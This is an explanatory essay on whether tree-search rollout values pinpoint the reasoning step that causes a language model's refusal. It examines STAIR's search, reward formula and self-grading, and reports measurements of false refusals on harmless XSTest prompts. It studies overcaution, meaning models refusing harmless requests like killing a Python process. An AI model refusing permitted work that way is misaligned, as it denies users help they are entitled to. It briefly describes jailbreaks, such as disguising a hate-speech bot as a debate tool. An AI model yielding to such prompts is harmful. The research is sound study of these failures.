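# How well value estimates from search rollouts identify the reasoning step that caused a refusal

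## Reasoning before refusing, and why steps are scored

Some safety training for language models scores each step of the model's reasoning. A program samples many continuations from that step, grades the resulting answers and averages the grades. Training then makes high-scoring steps more likely and low-scoring steps less likely. Ideally, when a model refuses a request it should have answered, the scores would identify the step that caused the refusal, but it is an open question whether they do.

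A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, called a chain of thought, before it answers. It produces both the chain of thought and the answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and everything it has already written influences what comes next. An ordinary chat model has no chain of thought, so if it refuses, the refusal has to start with its opening words. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) note in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* that a reasoning model's decision whether to refuse could form at the start of the chain of thought, at any point along it, or in the transition to the answer.

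A reasoning step is one sentence or block of the model's written reasoning. The text itself doesn't determine where a step ends. Yamaguchi and colleagues split the reasoning at sentence boundaries, while other projects train the model to put each step on its own line or inside a marked block.

A refusal is a final answer that declines the request, and a false refusal declines a harmless one. The standard examples use words with two meanings. *XSTest* (2023), a set of prompts that tests for false refusals, includes questions about how to "kill a Python process" (stop a running program) and how to "blow up a balloon". A model that refuses these has probably reacted to the verb. According to *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), pushing a model to catch more harmful requests can also make it refuse more of their harmless lookalikes. *XSTest* treats this as a trade-off and accepts some excess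 caution if it makes the model much safer on dangerous prompts.

Reasoning before answering can help a model avoid refusing a harmless request. *Think Before Refusal* (2025) prints three replies to the Python question, from versions of one small Llama model with different amounts of training in reflection. The version with no such training refused to assist with "illegal or harmful activities". The version with an intermediate amount advised against killing the process and suggested a restart. The version that had learned to reflect before every answer first noted that the question was about programming, then gave the command.

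The wording of the training examples matters too. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) split the refusals in a safety dataset into a stock apology and the explanation that follows it, and trained models on different combinations. A Llama model trained on both parts fully answered 39 percent of XSTest's harmless prompts. When trained on the explanations alone, it fully answered 71 percent, and it still complied with only 2 percent of the harmful requests in one standard test and 6 percent in another. The apologies therefore caused much of the unnecessary refusal, and nobody could have found this from the finished model's refusal rate alone.

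### One reward, many steps

Reinforcement learning, the usual way to train reasoning models, needs a reward, which is a number measuring how good the final answer was. Suppose a model writes forty sentences about the Python question and then refuses. A grader gives the answer a low reward, but that reward doesn't identify which of the forty sentences the model should stop writing.

This is the credit assignment problem, the problem of deciding how much each step contributed to an outcome. Suppose a commuter sleeps through the alarm, stops for coffee, takes the slow bus and misses the train. Missing the train doesn't show which of these to change. Taking a faster bus might have been enough, in which case a commuter who changes all three gives up the coffee unnecessarily.

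Much current training does roughly that. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of the problem, Zhang (2026) explains that common methods apply the same correction to every token of an answer, good or bad. Zhang calls this crude but workable for shorter texts. With enough samples, harmless steps appear in both good and bad answers, so the errors partly cancel. But texts have become longer. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 averages about 23,000 tokens on problems from one mathematics competition, and a single score for that many tokens gives very little information about any one of them. Zhang counts 56 methods, published between January 2024 and July 2026, that are mainly meant to distribute credit better.

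### Rollouts, trees and graders

The most important remedy here starts with the rollout, which is one continuation sampled from a given point in the reasoning through to a final answer. Language models choose each token partly by chance, so the same beginning can lead to different endings. A program can stop the model after any step and have it finish from there many times. If the commuter could restart the morning fifty times from the coffee shop door, counting the missed trains would show how bad the position was by then.

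The step value is the average reward of the rollouts that pass through a step. In *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024) give an example in which two of three rollouts from a partly finished solution are correct, so the value is two thirds. The value reflects all the text up to that point, including earlier steps, and depends on which model continues the solution. Subtracting the value just before a step from the value just after it gives the value difference, which comes closer to measuring that step's contribution.

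Running rollouts from every step of every answer wastes a lot of computation on unpromising text. Monte Carlo tree search spends it more selectively. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning*, trace the method to Rémi Coulom's work on computer Go, and it later became a core part of the Go program AlphaGo. In the language-model version the request is the root of a tree and each possible next step is a branch. The search repeats four phases:

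- **Selection.** Starting from the root, the program follows branches with a high average reward, with a bonus for branches it has rarely visited.
- **Expansion.** At the end of the path it has the model write several alternative next steps. Steps that share the same preceding text are sibling steps.
- **Rollout.** It lets the model continue from a new step to a final answer, and a grader rewards that answer.
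- **Reward back-propagation.** It passes the reward back up the tree to every step that led to the answer, and updates each step's average and visit count. (The algorithm that trains neural networks is also called backpropagation, but it is a different thing.)

The last phase is where a refusal at the end of a text becomes a mark against sentences near its beginning.

Developers can use the step values from a search to train a process reward model (PRM), which scores partial reasoning step by step. The older outcome reward model scores only the finished answer. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes using a PRM to choose the best of many finished answers, to steer a search while the model is still writing, or to supply rewards during reinforcement learning. It also describes a loop in which the improved model generates the next round of step data.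 If the first labels favour the wrong steps, the loop can carry that mistake into later rounds.

The other main use of step values is to train the model directly on comparisons, without a grader. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, takes pairs of texts, one marked as preferred, and raises the probability of the preferred text relative to the other. In step-level DPO the two texts are sibling steps, so the model learns which step to prefer at a particular point. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, observe that DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs, so the feedback stays the same while the model changes. If the search ranked a step higher for a bad reason, the optimization itself has no way to detect the error.

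### From human labels to sampled ones

Step scoring developed in mathematics, and at first people did the scoring. In the OpenAI paper *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) paid workers to mark each step in solutions to competition-style problems as positive, negative or neutral. A negative mark meant that the step was incorrect or unreasonable. The dataset, PRM800K, holds about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

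Lightman and colleagues used the PRM trained on these labels to choose among many sampled solutions and solved 78 percent of a 500-problem test set, well above the result with an outcome reward model. They attributed the gap to credit assignment. A model trained only on final answers has to infer where a wrong solution went wrong, whereas the human labels mark the first mistake. Final-answer grading also approves solutions that reach the right answer through bad reasoning.

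But the work was expensive. Each worker had to pass a 30-question screening test, and the researchers kept checking quality afterwards. They could not afford enough human labels for a tightly controlled comparison of training methods, so they used their own large PRM to label the data instead.

Later in 2023, Wang, Li and colleagues removed people from the labelling altogether in *Math-Shepherd*. They cut a solution off after a given step and had a second model finish it eight times. If any of the eight attempts reached the known correct answer, the step counted as good. They also tried using the fraction of successful attempts as a softer label. This produced about four times as much training data as PRM800K. Using the resulting grader in reinforcement learning raised one 7-billion-parameter model from 77.9 to 84.1 percent on grade-school problems. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that the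 labels were noisy and that the rollouts took a great deal of computing, but the method still cost far less than human annotators.

Lightman's workers judged whether a step was correct and reasonable, whereas Math-Shepherd defined a step's quality as its potential to lead to the correct answer. The two measures often agree in mathematics, so the change is easy to overlook. They can differ when the model later corrects a wrong step, or when it makes a serious mistake right after a sound one.

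Luo and colleagues at Google then tried to reduce the computation that rollouts require. Their method, OmegaPRM, uses binary search to find the first error in a wrong solution. It runs rollouts from the middle of the solution. If any of them reaches the right answer, the method treats the first half as sound and searches the second; if none does, it searches the first. Repeating this finds the suspect step in a 16-step solution after about 4 checks, instead of the 16 needed to check every step. The method also stores rollouts in a tree so that later searches can reuse them. The team collected more than 1.5 million step labels this way without human annotators.

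Researchers made each of these changes to save money, and later work had the same aim. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (Sun, Du and colleagues, 2025) reports that human labels are good but slow to produce and hard to extend to new subjects, while automatic labels are cheap but often worse. Its refined halving search cut labelling costs by 64 percent compared with checking steps in order.

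### The method moves to safety

Safety researchers adopted the method in 2025. In *STAIR*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) combined tree search, step-level DPO and a PRM to make reasoning safer. *VisuoAlign* (2025) applied the four search phases to models that handle images as well as text. *PRISM* (2025) used a similar search but passed only the helpfulness rewards back up the tree, and had a separate model score each step for safety. *ARMOR* (2025) compared sampled steps by checking each against a known correct analysis of the request, so its step scores did not have to come from the final answer. *COMPASS* (2026) trains search agents with step-wise DPO at the point where their behaviour first turns unsafe.

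Rollouts are harder to score for refusals than for mathematics, where a program can check them against an answer key. Whether a reply to a delicate question was a refusal, and whether it should have been one, is a matter of judgment, which developers usually leave to another language model. In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026), for example, the reward on harmless prompts averages a general helpfulness score with the grade from a model that rates replies from 1 (no refusal) to 5 (a complete shutdown).

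Whether a refusal should earn a high or low reward also depends on the request. On a harmless request, a refusal earns a low reward, and back-propagation lowers the scores of the steps before it. In the Python question, a helpful answer might earn a reward of 1 and a refusal 0. The model writes that the user wants to stop a program, then that killing is violent, then that it must avoid violent content, and it refuses. With invented numbers, a large sample of rollouts might put the value at 0.9 before the reasoning starts, 0.9 after the first step, 0.4 after the second and 0.1 after the third. The first step did not lower the value, and the remark about killing lowered it the most. But the search passes the zero from this refusal to all three steps, and if it has sampled only a few rollouts, the accurate first step may also end up with a poor score. The search could also penalize a sensible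 habit that the model needs for other requests, such as asking whether anyone might get hurt.

If the request is instead harmful, such as how to blow up a house, and the model refuses, the high reward raises the scores of the steps before the refusal. In one of those steps the model may reason that an explosion could kill people, and in another it may only note that the request contains the words "blow up". Both steps get credit, although the second gives no reason to refuse, and a model that learns to rely on it is more likely to refuse the question about the balloon. Final-answer grading in mathematics has the same problem, since it rewards faulty steps when they lead to a correct answer.

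The search can assign credit or blame to the wrong step. To check this directly, researchers could take the scores from a safety search, replace the steps one at a time, resample the rest of the reasoning each time, and see whether the steps with the most extreme scores change the probability of refusal most. No published study appears to have done this.

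## How tree search turns final answers into step scores

STAIR is useful to study in detail because Zhang and colleagues published its reward formula, search settings, grading prompts, code and models. They released a first version in February 2025 and presented the final one at ICML that July.

Zhang and colleagues wanted to fix a weakness in ordinary safety training. A model trained to answer harmful requests with an immediate apology may have learned little more than how to begin its reply. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets around safety training, for example by disguising the request as fiction or telling the model to start with "Sure, I'm happy to help". Once the model has begun its reply without the usual apology, it tends to comply. The researchers wanted their models to examine a request before deciding how to respond, and they used tree search to find out which ways of examining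 it led to good answers.

### Dividing the reasoning into steps

Zhang and colleagues started from two ordinary chat models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2-7B-Instruct, which first had to learn to reason in separate steps. They had a stronger model, GPT-4o, write step-by-step responses to nearly 20,000 prompts, about half of them harmful requests and half general questions. Each step is a block of text between two markers, with a title followed by the reasoning. The first block analyses the problem and may already mention risks, and the last block holds the final answer. Training on these examples taught both models the format.

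The blocks can be large. In one example from the paper, a jailbreak disguises a request for a bot that posts hate speech as a request for a social media bot that takes controversial positions for a debate class. The trained model refuses after a single block of reasoning that lists three concerns: the bot could break Twitter's terms of service, its posts could spread misinformation or hate speech, and helping build it would be ethically questionable. A search gives the whole block one score, so we can't tell from the score which concern, if any, led to the refusal. A search over single sentences, the unit that Yamaguchi and colleagues used, could at least score the three concerns separately.

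### Two hundred passes through the tree

For each prompt, the program makes 200 passes through the four phases of selection, expansion, rollout and back-propagation. During selection it uses a standard rule called UCB1. Wherever the tree branches, it computes this quantity for each sibling step and follows the highest:

v + c × √(ln N / n)

Here v is the step's average reward so far, n is the number of times the program has visited the step, and N is the number of times it has visited the text just before that step. The constant c, which Zhang and colleagues set to 1.5, controls how much the program favours steps it has rarely tried.

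Suppose the program has visited the preceding text 20 times. One possible next step has an average reward of 2.0 after 12 visits, so its bonus is 0.75 and its total is 2.75. Another has an average of 1.2, but after only 2 visits its bonus is 1.84 and its total is 3.04. The program therefore tries the second step again. If that step's average stays at 1.2, its total falls to 2.71, and the first step again has the higher total, at 2.76.

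When the program reaches a step it has visited before but not yet extended, the model writes four alternative next steps and the program picks one at random. The model continues from that step to a single final answer. The program computes the answer's reward and passes it back up the tree. After the last pass, the program runs one rollout from each step it has never visited, so every step in the tree has a score.

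In a tree that branches four ways, 200 rollouts spread evenly would give each of the 4 possible first steps 50 rollouts, each of the 16 second steps about 12, and each of the 64 third steps about 3. UCB1 gives fewer rollouts to steps with low averages, so some of those steps will have a score based on a single answer. Scores are therefore generally least reliable for the low-scoring steps, which are the ones a reader would take as the cause of the refusal.

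The search also samples more randomly than the finished model does in tests. Zhang and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, to 1.2. Any setting above 1 makes unlikely words more likely. To keep the text coherent, they limited each choice to the 50 most probable tokens, and then to the top tokens that together made up 90 percent of the probability. High randomness helps the search find four different next steps. But in their main tests the model picked the most probable token every time, so a step that often led to refusals during the search might rarely do so in those tests, or the reverse.

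Zhang and colleagues report that building one tree took about 15 seconds and fully training a model took 30 hours on eight GPUs. Once a tree is built, the program pairs sibling steps with clearly different values for step-level DPO. The same trees also supply the training data for a PRM.

### Combining safety and helpfulness in one reward

The search needs a single number for each final answer, but safety and helpfulness can pull in opposite directions. Detailed instructions for a crime are very helpful to the person who asked for them. Zhang and colleagues therefore give each answer a helpfulness rating H and a safety rating S, both between −1 and 1. S is positive for a safe answer and negative for an unsafe one. They combine the ratings in this formula:

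R = S·H + 2S

The reward is meant to have three properties. First, every safe answer should earn more than every unsafe one. The formula equals S × (H + 2), and H + 2 is always between 1 and 3, so the reward is positive for safe answers and negative for unsafe ones.

Greater helpfulness should also raise the reward of a safe answer and lower that of an unsafe one. If helpfulness H increases by some amount, the reward R changes by S times that amount, so R rises when the safety score S is positive and falls when S is negative.

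The last property is that when only one of the two aims matters for a prompt, the search makes the same selections as an ordinary search that uses only that aim's rating. If every answer is fully safe, S is 1 and the reward is H + 2, so the rewards of two answers differ by the same amount as their helpfulness ratings. If every answer has the lowest helpfulness rating, H is −1 and the reward is S.

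Zhang and colleagues also prove that the second and third properties narrowly restrict the formula. They assume that the effect of helpfulness on the reward depends only on safety, so the derivative of R with respect to H is some function F(S). Integrating gives R = F(S)·H + G(S), where G is also a function of safety. They also require rewards to differ exactly as the safety ratings do when H is held at a constant C, so G(S) must equal S − C·F(S), plus a constant. Choosing F(S) = S and C = −1, with no added constant, gives R = S·H + 2S.

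The first property needs a separate check because some formulas in this family don't have it. With C = 1, for instance, the reward would be S·H, so a safe but useless answer would get −1, the same as a harmful and fully helpful one.

| Final answer | S | H | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe and fully helpful | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Safe but unhelpful, such as a bare refusal | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Unsafe and unhelpful | −1 | −1 | −1 |
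| Unsafe and fully helpful | −1 | 1 | −3 |

Refusing a harmless request still earns a positive reward. If the model refuses to explain how to kill a Python process, the answer contains nothing dangerous, so it counts as safe and earns 1. A bare refusal to explain how to blow up a house also earns 1, so the reward alone doesn't show which refusal was justified.

The search can still favour the right steps because it compares steps from responses to the same prompt. On the Python question, a step that leads to helpful answers will average close to 3, and a step that leads to refusals will average close to 1. On the question about the house, answering instead of refusing earns a negative reward.

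But if the grading is unreliable, refusing can earn a higher average reward than helping. A fully helpful answer to the Python question earns 3 when graded correctly and −3 if the grader mistakes it for an unsafe one. If that mistake has probability p, the answer's average reward is 3 − 6p, which falls below the refusal's 1 once p exceeds one third. The search would then give its best scores to the steps that cause the false refusal. The one-third threshold is calculated from the reward formula, and Zhang and colleagues don't report how often such grading errors occurred.

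The selection rule can distort the averages even when every grade is right. Suppose the model's reasoning about the Python question includes a remark that killing is violent, and this step has four possible continuations. Three always end in a refusal worth 1. The fourth correctly treats the question as one about software and always ends in a helpful answer worth 3. If the model would choose all four equally often without the search, the step's average should be 1.5. But UCB1 favors continuations that have scored well, so it sends 17 of the first 20 rollouts to the helpful one, and the average becomes 2.7. The remark then looks almost harmless, although without the search it would lead to a refusal three times out of four.

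In the final version of the paper, Zhang and colleagues also compared four versions of the reward formula, using each for one round of training on search data from 2,000 prompts. The resulting models performed about equally well on tests of jailbreak resistance, general helpfulness and mathematics. None of these tests measured false refusals, which the choice of formula might have affected more.

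### The model grades its own answers

Zhang and colleagues had the model they were training supply the ratings. After each rollout, the program prompts the model to score the answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5 and, in a separate prompt, to classify the answer as safe or unsafe. The program then rescales both ratings to run from −1 to 1.

Each grading prompt contains the user's question and the final answer, but none of the reasoning in between. A careful step and a careless one therefore get the same score if the answers that follow them get the same ratings. *PRISM* uses a separate model to evaluate the steps themselves, which the search never does.

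Under the safety prompt, an answer to a harmful question must directly refuse, and anything else counts as unsafe. An answer to a harmless question must "align with human ethics" and contain no dangerous information. A false refusal meets both of these conditions, so only the helpfulness rating counts against it, and it earns 1 instead of 3.

The model has to classify a question as harmful or harmless from the text alone, which is harder when a harmful question is disguised. A teacher who really wanted a bot for a debate class could have typed almost the same words as the jailbreak described above. If the grader treats the teacher's request as a disguised attempt to spread hate speech, a helpful answer counts as unsafe and the refusal earns a higher reward.

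Zhang and colleagues also used a simple rule, based on the answer's length and whether it contains the word "sorry", to improve the grading of refusals to clearly risky questions. Where the rule applies, the final answer's wording directly affects the reward, and back-propagation carries that effect to the earlier steps. Rewarding "sorry" might encourage the unnecessary refusals that Kim and Kim traced to stock apologies, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test for this.

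Using the model as its own grader removes the need for human labels or a stronger outside model, but the ratings are noisy. Zhang and colleagues had a Llama model that had been through one round of search training write four answers to each prompt and choose the one it rated highest. Compared with writing a single answer, this slightly lowered its win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, from 32.9 to 32.0 percent, but raised its score on a jailbreak test from 0.70 to 0.74.

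Zhang and colleagues point out that the search reduces noise by averaging the ratings of many answers. Averaging doesn't remove an error that the model makes every time, though, and here the same model writes and grades the answers. If it consistently treats the word "kill" as a sign of violence, it may refuse the Python question in most rollouts and then mark the few helpful answers as unsafe. More rollouts would reduce the random variation in the scores but wouldn't correct this bias.

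### What training on the scores achieved

Zhang and colleagues ran the search and trained on the results three times, using the newly trained model in each round. Each round used 5,000 harmful and 5,000 general prompts. The second round added 1,000 jailbreaks, and the third added 2,000.

STAIR's main safety test was StrongReject, a set of harmful requests, combined with two strong jailbreak methods. GPT-4o rated how much harmful help each reply gave, and the "goodness score" is 1 minus that rating. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), which lists STAIR's result beside those of other methods, notes that this score is not a rate of unsafe answers. A goodness score of 0.88 therefore doesn't mean that 88 percent of the replies were safe.

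| Test | Llama: original | Llama: after format training | Llama: after three search rounds | Qwen: original | Qwen: after format training | Qwen: after three search rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongReject goodness score | 0.4054 | 0.6536 | 0.8798 | 0.3808 | 0.7356 | 0.8486 |
| Toxic WildChat prompts refused | 47.94% | 50.68% | 69.86% | 47.49% | 62.56% | 80.56% |
| Harmful XSTest prompts refused | 88.00% | 85.50% | 99.00% | 72.50% | 83.50% | 99.00% |
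| AlpacaEval wins against GPT-4 | 25.55% | 31.21% | 38.66% | 20.06% | 20.31% | 26.31% |
| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8k) | 85.60% | 86.05% | 87.64% | 87.49% | 84.61% | 85.75% |
| InfoFlow (privacy) | 0.4229 | 0.7876 | 0.7395 | 0.7221 | 0.8215 | 0.7644 |

Both models became much harder to jailbreak and did better on AlpacaEval, although safety training often makes models less helpful. When Zhang and colleagues instead trained the same Llama model on ordinary safety and helpfulness examples, its AlpacaEval score fell from 25.55 to 9.21 percent.

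The search doesn't account for all of the improvement. Learning to reason in blocks, before any search, accounts for about half of Llama's gain on StrongReject and three quarters of Qwen's. The rest came during the search rounds, so the step scores were evidently good enough to train on. Scores can be good enough for training without identifying causes. If steps that tend to come before good answers get higher scores, training on those scores can improve the answers even when the high-scoring steps didn't cause them.

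### False refusals

None of the four safety tests that Zhang and colleagues used could detect a false refusal. XSTest could have, because it contains 250 safe prompts as well as 200 unsafe ones (*PL-Guard*, 2026). But Zhang and colleagues ran only the unsafe prompts, on which a model that refused everything would have scored 100 percent.

The general tests would detect a model that refused everything, because it would fail at mathematics and lose on AlpacaEval. They are less suited to detecting a model that refuses only when a harmless question sounds dangerous.

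STAIR's later search rounds may have made the models refuse more harmless questions, but the evidence is indirect and weak. It comes from InfoFlow, a privacy test scored as a correlation. Qwen's score reached 0.8646 after the second round and fell to 0.7644 after the third. Llama's peaked at 0.7998 after the first round and ended at 0.7395. Zhang and colleagues don't discuss these declines, but they attribute Llama's very low score of 0.0503 after training with a rival method, SACPO, to refusals of harmless privacy questions. The same cause could explain STAIR's declines, but they are far smaller than SACPO's, and both models still finished above their original scores.

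Much better evidence comes from an outside study, *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which tested the finished STAIR models on the 250 harmless XSTest prompts. The original Llama model answered 93.6 percent of them and the STAIR version answered 64.0 percent, so false refusals rose from 16 to 90. The STAIR version of Qwen answered 58.4 percent. Cao and colleagues report a figure for a newer Qwen model but not for the one STAIR started from, so the size of Qwen's decline is unknown.

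Across three tests of false refusal, Cao and colleagues found that the STAIR version of Llama averaged 77.0 percent and the original 93.3 percent. They were promoting a competing method, so their result calls for some caution. But they are unlikely to have simply run the model incorrectly, because they also found that STAIR greatly improved Llama's resistance to jailbreaks, as its developers had reported, and barely changed its average on three reasoning tests.

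Yinpeng Dong, who developed STAIR with Zhang and colleagues, said in an April 2025 talk that they had used the framework to make RealSafe-R1, a safer version of DeepSeek-R1. Dong acknowledged that it also refused too much in some conversations, and Cao and colleagues found that it answered only 51.6 percent of the harmless XSTest prompts. But Cao and colleagues describe RealSafe-R1 as trained on safety reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 had written and don't mention a tree search, so its false refusals provide little evidence about step scores.

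STAIR's false refusals don't yet prove that the step scores were at fault either, because the training prompts could also have caused them. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o to remove prompts that weren't truly harmful from their main harmful set, and took harmless prompts from a general collection of questions. They don't describe a set of harmless prompts chosen for looking dangerous. If the search rarely ran on prompts like the Python question, it had few chances to compare a false refusal with a helpful answer, and the model would have learned little about the difference even from perfect scores.

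Cao and colleagues did include such prompts in the training data for their own method. More than a third of the 80,426 examples are harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks. A Llama model trained on this data answered 97.2 percent of XSTest's harmless prompts. The two methods differ in many other ways, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the choice of prompts mattered.

Format training came before the search and taught the models to look for risks, so it could also have contributed to the false refusals. Cao and colleagues tested only the finished STAIR models. Running the same 250 prompts after format training and again after each search round would show when the false refusals appeared. If most appeared during the search rounds, researchers would still need to separate the effects of the step scores, the self-grading and the choice of prompts.

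## What a step's score measures, and what it means to cause a refusal

A low score on a reasoning step could mean that a refusal is now likely, that the step made a refusal more likely, or that the step is wrong. A score can be good evidence for one of these claims and poor evidence for the others.

Suppose again that a user asks how to kill a Python process. In step 1 the model restates the request, in step 2 it reads "kill" as violence, and in step 3 it concludes that its policy forbids an answer. It then refuses. To see how the refusal developed, we run a very large number of rollouts from each point. In this invented example, the model refuses in 30 percent of rollouts from the question alone, 35 percent of those from the end of step 1, 90 percent after step 2 and 98 percent after step 3.

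### Values, differences and contrasts

Let s be all the text before a step, including the user's request. Let z be the step and R the reward of the final answer. The value just before the step is

V(s) = E[R | s]

where E[R | s] means the average reward of the answers the model would give if it continued from s. In the same notation, the step value is

V(s, z) = E[R | s, z]

The value difference is V(s, z) − V(s), which reinforcement learning researchers call the advantage. To compare a step with a sibling step z′, we subtract one step value from the other:

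V(s, z) − V(s, z′)

Both siblings follow the same text, so nothing in the earlier reasoning can explain this contrast.

STAIR gives a reward of 3 for full help and 1 for a bare refusal, so a model that refuses with probability p and otherwise helps fully has a value of 3(1 − p) + p = 3 − 2p.

| Text so far | Probability of refusal | Value | Value difference | Is the latest step wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
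| The question alone | 0.30 | 2.40 | | |
| Step 1: restates the request | 0.35 | 2.30 | −0.10 | No |
| Step 2: reads "kill" as violence | 0.90 | 1.20 | −1.10 | Yes |
| Step 3: concludes that policy forbids an answer | 0.98 | 1.04 | −0.16 | Yes, though it follows from step 2 |

The largest drop in value comes at step 2, where the model misread the question. If we looked for the lowest value instead, we would blame step 3, even though the model was already refusing 90 percent of the time before it wrote that step.

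*Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal et al., 2024) describes the same problem in searches for mathematical solutions. In its example, a search that keeps the partial solutions with the highest values retains a step that lowered the chance of a correct answer by 0.05, because that step followed a promising start. The search discards a step that raised the chance by 0.20 from a worse start. The paper proposes scoring a step by its "progress", the value difference.

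STAIR partly avoids the problem because its step-level DPO compares siblings. For their PRM, however, Zhang and colleagues paired partial solutions with the same number of steps, whether or not they shared any earlier reasoning. A PRM trained on such pairs learns which partial solution is more likely to end well, but the reason may be several steps back.

The value can also drop without any change in the refusal rate. Suppose a step leads the model to write vaguer answers, so that each non-refusal earns 2 instead of 3, while the refusal rate stays at 30 percent. The value falls from 2.40 to 1.70, a drop more than half as large as the one at step 2. Anyone explaining refusals should therefore count the refusals among the rollouts as well as average the reward.

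The value after one step is also the value before the next, so the value differences along a response add up to the final reward minus the starting value. Here the differences are −0.10, −1.10, −0.16 and, when the model writes the refusal itself, −0.04. They total −1.40, which is the refusal's reward of 1 minus the starting value of 2.40. *Skill or Luck?* (Pan and Schölkopf, 2024) derives this property for any setting in which the only randomness comes from the agent's own choices, as it does when a language model reasons without outside tools.

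The scores therefore account for the whole loss without counting any of it twice, but that doesn't prove they divide it correctly among the steps. Any series of numbers that starts at 2.40 and ends at 1 has differences that add up to −1.40, including one that spreads the loss evenly over every step. The argument for using value differences therefore has to depend on how rollouts produce them.

### Why rollouts can measure causes

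Finished responses are weak evidence about what caused a refusal. If responses that mention violence end in refusal more often, that might be because their requests were more violent.

Rollouts allow a better comparison. In most reinforcement learning environments a program can only restart from the beginning, but as Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025) note in *VinePPO*, a language model can continue from any partial text. They estimate the value difference from K rollouts that start just before a step and K that start just after it. The estimate is unbiased, meaning it doesn't tend to be too high or too low, but with few rollouts any single estimate can be far off.

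This procedure amounts to an experiment. He, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures*, give the formal argument for AI agents that work on software. In the notation used above, their result is

E[R | s, do(z)] = E[R | s, z]

The expression do(z) means that an experimenter inserts the step, whatever the model would have written. The equation holds because once the earlier text is fixed, only the random draw of tokens determines whether the model writes z. That draw is unrelated to the request's difficulty or how the later draws will turn out. The step is therefore assigned at random, like the drug in a medical trial. So when rollouts after step 2 end in refusal far more often than rollouts after a sibling, the choice of step caused the increase.

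He and colleagues also give three conditions for the argument to hold. The record must contain everything the model could see, which it doesn't if a system drops or condenses earlier text to save space. Any outside tools must respond the same way on a second run. And the model must have some chance of writing the step. If it always writes the same step, the rollouts contain no alternatives, and an experimenter has to supply one.

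Training results suggest that these estimates are useful. When Kazemnejad and colleagues used them for reinforcement learning in mathematics, their models matched the competing methods' best scores in as little as a third of the time. The usual alternative, a separate network trained to predict values, was barely better than chance at ranking alternative steps. In *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) had a model find the first mistake in its own failed solution, go back to just before it, and try several new continuations. Their method outperformed standard training across ten reasoning benchmarks. On programming problems, it also learned two to three times faster than a version that went back to a random step.

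But measuring small effects takes many rollouts. In the Python example, about 5 rollouts before step 2 and 5 after it would make its effect twice the standard error, a rough threshold for telling an effect from noise. Step 3 would need about 70 at each point and step 1 about 700, whereas STAIR's search makes 200 passes through the whole tree. Most steps may be more like step 1 than step 2. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that most steps in mathematical solutions barely changed the chance of success. In a study of agents, He and colleagues ran 8 continuations from each of 190 points in the agents' work and concluded that the steps' effects were too weak to locate with a practical amount of computation.

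The argument also applies only to rollouts that the model samples freely. It therefore doesn't cover the averages in STAIR's tree, which UCB1 skews towards branches that have scored well.

### Compared with what?

Every causal effect is a comparison. A doctor who asks what a drug did has to compare it with something, such as a placebo or an older drug. A reasoning step has an enormous number of possible alternatives, and its effect depends on which of them we compare it with.

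*Direct Advantage Estimation* (Pan, Gürtler and colleagues, 2021) suggests comparing an action with what would normally have happened, an idea from the philosophical literature on causation. The value difference compares a step with the model's usual behaviour at that point, because V(s) is an average over all the steps the model might write next, weighted by how often it writes them.

As a result, the more often a model makes a mistake, the less the value difference shows it. Suppose that after step 1 the model misreads "kill" one third of the time, with a value of 1.20, and recognizes a question about software the other two thirds of the time, with a value of 2.85. The average is 2.30, as in the table, so the misreading has a value difference of −1.10. Now suppose a second model has the same two step values but makes the misreading 95 percent of the time. Its average before the step is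 about 1.28, so the misreading's value difference is only −0.08.

The sibling contrast is −1.65 for both models, so in principle it doesn't have this problem. But the search can only make the comparison if it samples the better sibling. If the second model writes four alternatives, as in STAIR, all four will be misreadings about 81 percent of the time. They will then all score about 1.20, and the search will have no evidence that a better step was available.

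In *InT* (2026), a model checks its own failed solution against a reference solution, picks out a step it considers wrong and proposes a replacement. Rollouts from the replacement solved more of the hard problems than ordinary rollouts did. The method compares the step with a good alternative instead of a typical one. For the second Python model, it would show the full contrast of 1.65 if the proposed replacement were the correct reading.

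Which comparison is right depends on what "normal" means. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, argues that describing how events depend on one another isn't enough to settle what caused what, and adds a theory of defaults. People often treat a departure from what should have happened as the cause, even if it happens all the time. If a night guard sleeps through every shift, we still blame the guard for a burglary. By that standard, the second model's misreading caused its refusal. But the value difference compares the step with what the model usually does, and since the model usually misreads the request, the difference is small.

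A step's score also depends on which model writes the continuations. Setlur and colleagues point out that a very capable model can reach the right answer from almost any partial solution, so almost every step has a value difference near zero. The same is true for a very weak model, because it fails from everywhere. They found that rollouts from a different model could give more useful scores than rollouts from the model they were training. To explain a refusal, however, we need rollouts from the model that refused, sampled the way it will run in use. If a second model always corrects the misreading of "kill", step 2 will look harmless in its rollouts, even though that step leads the first model to refuse.

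### Explaining one refusal

*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) distinguishes general claims, such as "smoking causes lung cancer", from claims about actual causes, such as "this man's smoking gave him cancer last year". Value differences fall somewhere between the two, because they describe one particular piece of text but average over everything the model might have written after it.

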